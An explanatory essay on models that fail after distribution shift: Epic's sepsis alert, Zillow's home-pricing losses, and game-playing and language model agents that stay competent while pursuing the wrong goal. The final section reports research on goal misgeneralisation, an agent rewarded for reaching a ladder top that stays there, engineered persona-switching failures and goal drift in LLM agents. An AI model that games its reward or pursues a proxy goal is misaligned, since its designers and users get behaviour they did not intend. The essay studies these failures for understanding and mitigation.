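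$$\text{share of alerts that are correct}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

At Michigan, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The table applies those figures to two hospitals with 10,000 stays each, one with sepsis in 7% of stays and the other in 2%:

| | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 231 | 66 |
| False alarms | 1,581 | 1,666 |
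| Share of alerts that are correct | **13%** | **4%** |
| False alarms per correct alert | 7 | 25 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes because most patients in both hospitals don't have sepsis, but the second hospital has far fewer real cases to find. This is a pure label shift, so the AUROC would be identical in both. A buyer who saw only that number wouldn't know that nurses in the second hospital would answer 25 false alarms for each real case.

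### The model ranks patients less well in some hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients' other illnesses as well as in how common sepsis is. A research letter by Lyons and colleagues (2023) covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

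Patel and colleagues obtained separate results for each hospital, and AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The link between AUROC and sepsis rates depends heavily on two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. In the other seven, sepsis rates ranged from 4% to 8% and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.72, with little relation between the two. The evidence that accuracy varies between hospitals is strong, but nine are too few to establish why.

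Patel and colleagues at Northwell, a New York health system, reviewed 22 validations of Epic's prediction tools. Only three tested the sepsis model, which had a combined AUROC of 0.65. That average provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because two of the three studies took place at the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods and the third was the nine-hospital letter.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's response that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients.

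### Inputs that record what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a test for lactate in the blood, antibiotics or fluids. Those orders go into the record that the model reads, and the score may then rise because the doctor has already worked out what is wrong. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this using 77,582 stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points:

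| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of those orders as well | **0.47** | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert gave the doctor essentially no information at the time when a warning would have been most useful. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria, so the usual test of the model counts many scores that came too late to matter.

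Early records also contain less information of every kind, which would make any model perform worse. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore be unrelated to copying doctors.

The method may also exaggerate the difference between the rows. Patients with sepsis typically stayed 268 hours and the others 86, so the sepsis patients had more chances to reach a high score over the whole stay. Before treatment they probably had fewer chances than the others, because they met the criteria after a median of five hours.

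Despite those reservations, the result matters to anyone buying such a tool. An order for a blood culture resembles the shortcuts in the leaf photographs, since it predicts the recorded diagnosis very well without helping with the real task. Its meaning also depends on local habits. If one hospital orders cultures for every fever and another only for patients who look very ill, an order is stronger evidence of sepsis at the second, and a model with fixed weights can't be right for both.

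### More alerts when COVID-19 arrived

A hospital's patients can also change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

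Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, losing them would have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%. The rest must have come from new or sicker patients.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. But hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert mainly around bacterial infections. Even a correct alert about a patient with COVID-19 could lead to treatment with antibiotics, which don't work against the virus.

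### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one list of weights, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

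| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | AUROC | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | **14** | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | **37** | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also held up much better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Because every site had retrained the model, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design.

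The thresholds vary so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The earlier arithmetic is incomplete because specificity also varies between hospitals. With Oregon's specificity of 88%, only 8% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct, because sepsis is so rare there. In fact 20% were correct, because MetroHealth's specificity was 96%. Rare sepsis increases the proportion of false alarms, but in a hospital with less sepsis, patients with and without it may also be easier to tell apart.

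These AUROC figures are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to identify as not having sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' test, AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The new version still does better when both versions are tested on the same patients, which is the fair comparison.

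The results are less encouraging when researchers score every prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience, than when they score each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, using the second version without local retraining. Taking the highest score for each patient gave an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring the predictions every hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for too many alarms, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one.

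### A model that moved well

A sepsis model can perform well in a new health system. Duke University's health system developed one called Sepsis Watch, and Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Across 205,005 emergency visits at four sites in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96.

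This is good evidence that a model can still work after moving from a university hospital to community hospitals. It doesn't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because nobody ran both on the same patients in this study. Emergency visits also include many easy cases, and the second Epic version scored almost as high at Emory and MetroHealth.

False alarms remained common too. Valan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.18 to 0.25. This measure is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

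### Harmful, or only less useful than promised?

The studies establish that the first version performed worse in many hospitals than Epic's figures suggested. Whether it destroyed value depends on how the same hospital, with the same doctors, would have done without the alert. Missing 67% of sepsis cases does no harm by itself, but it does harm if staff look for sepsis less carefully than before when they see no alert.

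False alarms have costs of their own. Kamran and colleagues list unnecessary antibiotics, attention drawn away from sicker patients, and alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many alarms start to ignore them. At Michigan, the model would have raised about 6,100 false alarms to find the 183 patients in Epic's statement. If all 183 benefited, and the correct alerts about patients already under treatment cost nothing, the alert did net good only if

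$$183\,b>6{,}100\,k\qquad\text{or about}\qquad b>33\,k$$

where *b* is the average benefit to one of those patients and *k* is the average cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a nurse two minutes, 33 of them take about an hour, which is a small price for a real chance of saving a life. If many false alarms lead to needless antibiotics, or if staff ignore the alert when it is right, the balance could easily tip the other way.

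Direct evidence on whether the model helps patients is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies of sepsis alerts in general and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. That is a reason to think a decent alert can help, but it is an association across many systems and doesn't show that Epic's model helps.

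The first version probably did much less good than its developer's figures implied, and it may have done net harm, though this is unproven. The lack of reported injuries is little reassurance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the tool did not need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and that nobody had to report it centrally when faulty AI led to poor care.

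More accuracy studies of the same kind would not settle the matter. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Alerts about patients whose sepsis nobody ever recognised would therefore count as false alarms, although these are the patients an alert could help most. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the alert look correct.

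A randomised trial would avoid both problems. The software would score every patient, but staff would see the alerts for only half of them, or on only half of the wards. Researchers would then compare deaths from any cause, the time until patients with sepsis got antibiotics, and how many other patients got antibiotics they did not need. Such trials are feasible. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues published one that tested whether a sepsis warning system in an emergency department got antibiotics to patients sooner. Assigning whole wards would also help reveal alert fatigue, since a nurse tired of false alarms from one patient may respond more slowly to the next.

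## Zillow's house-price model and the purchases it guided

The American property website Zillow used its house-price model to help set the prices at which it bought homes. It closed its home-buying business in November 2021, after paying more for thousands of houses than it later expected to sell them for.

### From publishing estimates to buying houses

In 2006 Zillow launched the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. Zillow's 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, puts the Zestimate's median error at 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for unlisted ones. The estimate for an unlisted $400,000 house would be wrong by more than $29,000 about half the time. Errors of this size did little harm while people used the estimate as a rough guide.

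In 2018 Zillow started Zillow Offers, which made owners quick cash offers, renovated the houses it bought and resold them. Firms that do this are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. At first, Zillow based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022), Zillow announced in February 2021 that the Zestimate would serve as its initial offer in some markets.

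Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032. It stopped making new offers in mid-October and blamed a backlog of renovations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), two weeks later it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. When it announced the closure on 2 November, it held about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200, RISMedia (2021) reported.

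In that announcement, Zillow (2021) cut the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The cut was about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter. Zillow also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff, or about 2,000 people.

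These are the results of Zillow's home-buying division, in millions of dollars. The costs include write-downs but exclude interest and most selling and staff costs:

| Quarter | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020 | 304 | 281 | +23 |
| January–March 2021 | 704 | 645 | +60 |
| April–June 2021 | 777 | 708 | +70 |
| July–September 2021 | 1,186 | 1,423 | **−237** |
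| October–December 2021 | 3,348 | 3,332 | +16 |

Without the write-down, the third quarter would have shown a surplus of about $67 million. The houses Zillow sold that summer still brought in more than their direct costs, so anyone watching completed sales would have had little warning about the houses it was buying.

The Real Deal (2022) put the division's loss for the year at $880 million. Losses on unsold homes were lower than Zillow had expected, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results* (2022), and write-downs for the whole year came to $408 million.

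### How a model that is right on average can lose money

In an invented example, a company estimates the value of 100 houses, each worth $300,000. It overestimates half of them by $30,000 and underestimates the other half by the same amount. It then offers to buy each house at the estimated price. The owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers at or above that value.

| | 50 overestimated houses | 50 underestimated houses |
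|---|---|---|
| Offer | $330,000 | $270,000 |
| Owner's answer | Accepts | Refuses |
| Company's result per house | **−$30,000** | No purchase |

The average error over the 100 houses is zero, yet the buyer loses $30,000 on each of the 50 houses it buys, or $1.5 million in total. The underestimates can't offset these losses because the owners of undervalued houses don't sell. Economists call this adverse selection, in which sellers who know more than the buyer about what they are selling accept the deals that are bad for the buyer.

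If the estimate is the true value plus an error *e*, an owner in this example sells only when *e* is zero or more. The model can have an average error of zero over all houses and still have a positive one over the houses the company buys:

$$\mathbb{E}[e]=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb{E}[e\mid e\ge 0]>0$$

The second average is about 8.6% of a house's value if the errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 7.26%. This figure illustrates the scale of the problem and is not an estimate of what Zillow overpaid, because its real sellers didn't know their homes' values exactly and its offers weren't simply Zestimates.

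The sepsis model did worse in hospitals unlike those it was built on. A price model can fail even in the same city and month in which it passed its test, because the held-out test covers all houses that sell, while the company bears the errors only on houses whose owners accept its offer. Making offers therefore creates a distribution shift, specifically a concept shift. When two houses have the same inputs to the model, the owner of the worse one is more likely to accept, so weighting the training examples by their inputs can't correct for the shift.

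### The optimiser's curse and its correction

Selection can cause losses even when nobody knows more than the buyer. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, this average overestimate rises to about 1.54.

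The general argument is short. Let *v* be an option's true value and *v̂* its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate *c*, for chosen, and the one that is truly best *b*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as *b*'s, and its true value is no higher than *b*'s, so:

$$\hat v_c-v_c\;\ge\;\hat v_b-v_b$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best correct. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some simulated figures in the original paper and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

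An iBuyer faces this problem if it goes after the houses with the largest gap between estimated value and asking price. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before comparing them. Smith and Winkler did so with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes. In the simplest case, with *μ* as the average value of all the houses, *τ* as the spread of their true values and *σ* as the spread of the errors, the corrected estimate is:

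$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v-\mu)$$

The 100 houses in the example all have the same true value, so *τ* is zero, every corrected estimate is $300,000, and the company then breaks even.

Real houses differ in true value. If *τ* and *σ* are both $30,000, an estimate of $330,000 shrinks to $315,000, which is the average true value of houses with that estimate. A buyer who picks the house with the highest corrected estimate will no longer be disappointed on average, as long as *μ*, *τ* and *σ* are right.

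But shrinking doesn't fully protect a buyer from sellers who know more. If the company offers its corrected estimate of $315,000, owners whose houses are worth more than that will refuse. If values and errors follow bell curves, the houses it buys are worth about $298,000 on average, so it loses an average of about $17,000 on each. It would have lost about $24,000 by offering the uncorrected $330,000. To avoid a loss, the company must also account for owners accepting only when their houses are worth no more than the offer.

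Shrinking estimates towards an average also doesn't help with an error that affects every house at once. If a company expects prices across a city to rise by 8% and they rise by 3%, that average is too high as well.

### Sellers who knew more than the model

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on adverse selection, using iBuyers' transactions from 2013 to 2018. The firms paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable homes and earned a gross margin of about 5% between purchase and sale. Basic facts about a house, together with its area and date of sale, explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices but only 68% in other sales. Other buyers evidently used information that the algorithms lacked, such as the view or the state of the house next door. This information was missing from the model's inputs,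 whereas the farm programs left soil and water out of their objective.

iBuyers also avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from such data, and earned their lowest returns on the difficult homes they did buy. That is what one would expect if sellers were exploiting their mistakes. On the other hand, the firms resold their houses for about 1.6% more than other sellers got for similar ones, which suggests that in those years they weren't generally buying houses with hidden faults.

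In June 2021, it took under 30 days to find a buyer for the typical listed home in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. So an owner with a good house had little reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market that fast, about 80% of the houses that an iBuyer had judged to be in good condition were actually poor ones.

They argue that iBuyers should have cut back in those conditions. But their data end before Zillow's losses, and they decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded. Sellers also knew more than Zillow in earlier years, when its home-buying division made a gross profit. Rising prices may have hidden the problem, since a house bought for 5% too much still sells at a gain if prices rise 8% before resale. Records of which houses Zillow overpaid for, and what inspectors found in them, would be much better evidence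 than a simulation.

### A market that became harder to forecast

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The Zestimate estimates what a house is worth today, but Zillow Offers had to predict what the house would sell for after months of renovation and waiting.

Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing data firm Zonda, supported this account. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Wolf said that "COVID broke our models" and that it was no surprise they struggled.

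The errors seem to have gone in both directions. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, investors who later sued Zillow alleged that its algorithm had at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so the company bought fewer homes than planned. Errors that cancel out over a year can still be very expensive, because the company misses purchases when forecasts are too low and loses money on every house it buys when they are too high.

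Buchak and colleagues note that house prices were still rising in most markets during 2021, which should have helped anyone who owned thousands of homes. Zillow could still have lost money if prices rose more slowly than it had forecast. It had also upgraded the Zestimate that year to react faster to current trends, and a model like that might project a brief surge too far ahead. Testing this would require Zillow's month-by-month forecasts for the homes it bought.

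### Managers who raised the offers

In the lawsuit, investors give a third explanation, that people overrode the model. Judge Thomas Zilly summarised their allegations in a 2024 ruling that Zillow (2026) attached to its appeal to the US Supreme Court. According to the investors, Zillow was falling behind its rivals and launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Purchasing managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's offers, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand.

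On a $400,000 house, a 7% increase in the offer is $28,000, close to the average write-down of $31,000 per home. It would also turn the usual 3.6% discount into a premium of about 3%. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and some increase may have been reasonable if the algorithm's offers had been too low.

These are allegations, and the judge was deciding only whether investors could sue as a group. But Zillow's own argument on appeal supports part of them. The company said it had not revealed its use of "manual overlays" until after the period covered by the lawsuit, which implies that it did use them. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that three weeks later the company agreed to a settlement, which still needs a judge's approval. If approved, it would leave the allegations untested at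 trial.

The investors also alleged that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less work. Repairs were delayed, so Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead and pay to hold empty houses for longer. The cost of holding homes that were up for sale rose from $11 million in 2020 to $62 million in 2021.

The raised offers are the most convincing explanation for why Zillow bought so many overpriced homes so quickly. The model may still have contributed, because managers would have had less reason to override it if its offers had been keeping up with the market. Higher offers would also have attracted owners of good houses and made Zillow overpay for those too, so much of the loss may have had little to do with what sellers knew about their houses.

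### Zillow's rivals

Other iBuyers faced the same market with similar technology. Buchak and colleagues report that these companies appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow had kept expanding. This suggests that Zillow's own decisions helped cause its sudden loss.

But its rivals haven't shown that the business works. Tomasz Piskorski, one of Buchak's co-authors, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that Redfin closed its home-buying programme in 2022 and that Opendoor, the best-known survivor, has persistently lost money. In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor's revenue was 43.7% lower than a year earlier and its operating margin was −16.3%, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Piskorski allows that such firms may still be growing towards profit, as Amazon once did.

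Piskorski blames the combination of fast offers and imperfect prices. In the researchers' simulations, an iBuyer with a valuation error just above 5% attracts so many owners of problem houses that its market share collapses. Taking longer to inspect each house doesn't solve this, because sellers are paying for speed. When the researchers added ten days to the closing time, the simulated iBuyer's share of sales fell from about 5% to below 1%. Even with perfect pricing technology, iBuyers would handle only about 20% of sales.

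Zillow also gave a business reason for closing. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, it said that consistent profits would require a very large operation, which would tie up too much capital and earn too low a return. A better price model would have reduced the losses of 2021, but the business might still not have been worth running.

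Zillow Offers left Zillow's shareholders much worse off than if the company had never bought houses. The loss to society was smaller, because when Zillow paid $30,000 too much for a house, the seller gained $30,000. But the money Zillow spent on holding empty houses was largely wasted.

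## Game-playing agents that stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal

Zillow's prices were wrong for the houses it bought. A system can also fail while doing almost everything competently, because training has taught it to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have studied this mainly in simple video games, where they can move one object and see how the agent, the program playing the game, changes its behaviour.

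### The coin that moved

The best-known case uses CoinRun, a running and jumping game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Monsters and other obstacles stand in between, and touching one ends the level. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million time steps. They used PPO, the algorithm also used to train the crop-management network. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, which always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and crossed the level, but they generally ran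 past the coin to the end.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. That rate overstates how well it pursued the coin, because many coins lie along its route. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent could have gained the other 3.6 points by surviving longer. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

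When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents skipped far fewer coins in the test, and moving it in more levels reduced the skipping further. Shah and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Their agent then collected coins throughout the level, including in places where none had appeared during training.

### Why training could not separate the two goals

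"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward whenever the coin is at the end:

| Level | Position of the coin | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for going to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level with one monster | At the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training level with three monsters | At the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test level | On a ledge off the main route | 10 | **0** |

Another million training levels like the first two would not help, because both goals would earn the same reward on every one. The goal the agent acquires then depends on what its network learns most easily, and moving right appears to be easier to learn than finding a coin. Shortcuts in leaf photographs arise in much the same way.

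Levels with a moved coin favour agents that seek the coin over agents that run to the end, but only slightly if such levels are rare. Suppose 2% of levels have a moved coin, and an agent that always runs to the end misses 44.5% of those coins, as the crude program did. It would lose an average of only 0.09 of the 10 points available per level. In CoinRun, that small difference was enough to change what the agents learned.

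Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that 108 maze agents usually followed shape more than colour. Developers therefore can't rely on a simple rule to predict which feature an agent will follow.

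Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on one target and then on another. After the second stage, the agents were still biased toward the first target's features, even when the new target did not share them. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave some of the old goal in place.

### Lost skill, misdirected skill and a faulty reward

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure **goal misgeneralisation**. After a distribution shift, the agent stays competent, but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one its reward pays for. Write *R* for the intended reward and *R′* for another reward, with π*ᴿ* and π*ᴿ′* for policies that maximise each. Armstrong and colleagues define the failure as a policy π for which

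$$\text{in training: }\ \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\approx\pi^{R}\qquad\qquad\text{after the shift: }\ \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}$$

In CoinRun, *R* pays for the coin and *R′* pays for reaching the end.

An agent that has lost its skill scores badly too, but its behaviour no longer serves any goal well. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck. A statistical test that Orseau, McGill and Legg published in 2018 can distinguish lost skill from pursuit of the wrong goal. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by the agent heading for some goal or by fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. Langosco and colleagues tried the test on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misdirected path was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path that imitated lost skill. The calculation quickly becomes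 impractical in larger worlds.

A faulty reward produces a third kind of failure, in which the agent scores well on the reward while doing something its designers did not want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that received reward for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, loses reward by running past the coin.

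Goal misgeneralisation is closer to wrong prediction than to an incomplete objective. The CoinRun reward left nothing out, and more varied levels revealed the fault and largely fixed it. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a real system can have both problems. Its designers may write an imperfect reward, and the system may then learn a goal that differs even from that reward.

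### When skill makes the result worse

The CoinRun agent did not destroy value, since collecting 59% of the coins by accident earns an average of about 5.9 points a level and standing still earns nothing.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did fall below the no-action baseline. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, it had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner program sometimes showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order.

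The agent kept following its partner, although training had rewarded it only for visiting the right spheres. It built up a large negative score, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Its skill made the score worse, because an agent that got stuck on the first obstacle would have visited few wrong spheres. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake.

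In a second experiment, an agent destroyed its own source of reward because it became more skilled. It earned a point for each tree it cut down in a small world with room for ten trees, and it kept learning as it acted. New trees appeared more often when more were standing. The chance of a new tree was about 29% per turn with nine trees standing, but one in a million with none. At first the agent rarely managed to cut a tree, so the forest stayed nearly full. As it improved, it cleared the forest in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing, but in versions where an empty forest could not regrow, the loss was permanent.

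Making an agent more capable can increase the damage it does if it has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a program that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the program better at planning towards the wrong goal.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

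Ordinary training gives rare levels little weight. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. With *V* for expected reward and θ for a level, the aim is to find the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

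$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Bigl[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\Bigr]$$

Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has its coin off the main route. An agent that always runs to the end loses an average of 0.01 points per level, which ordinary training could easily fail to correct. But its regret on that one level is 10, so a training method that searches for high-regret levels would select that level and train the agent on it repeatedly.

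The researchers prove that a policy with the wrong goal can pass ordinary training if levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the share of these levels must be no larger than the reward shortfall allowed in training. This shows only that such a policy could pass, not that training would produce one. They also prove that a policy within the same tolerance of the smallest worst-case regret can't fail in this way, whatever mix of those levels it later meets, but this result assumes that the search for bad levels works perfectly.

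In their experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training also needed only about 1% of levels to be exceptions, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun doesn't hold generally.

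The strongest method succeeded in all three of the study's games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for every level, which real tasks rarely allow. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The agent had seldom done well on the rare levels, so its estimated regret, the gap between the best possible score and its own, was too small there. The methods also need a correct reward on unusual levels and a way to find or create at least one such level.

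Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a CoinRun agent without using rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm compared 50 unfamiliar levels with the training levels and produced two possible goals. A person could pick the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins, up from 59.13%.

### Tests on language models

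An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from written instructions, but its training can still lead it to pursue something else. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cross a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

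The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. This did little harm, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs. On a harder grid with two equally short routes, it took the route with the key 67% of the time. It succeeded in 71% of runs with a key and 76% without one, but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be due to chance.

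Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a much sharper failure in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero.

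The training had mainly made the model more likely to answer as Alice. With *w* for the probability of doing so, its policy was roughly

$$\pi=w\,\pi_{\text{Alice}}+(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{Bob}}$$

and *w* rose from about a half to almost 1. The model had not forgotten how to answer the questions, since it could still do so under the other label. Barzdukas and colleagues built it to fail this way, so the result establishes that such a failure is possible but not that normal training causes it.

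Ordinary language models also stray from their instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated this "goal drift" and found that every agent drifted further when it had to adapt over long tasks under pressure from competing goals.

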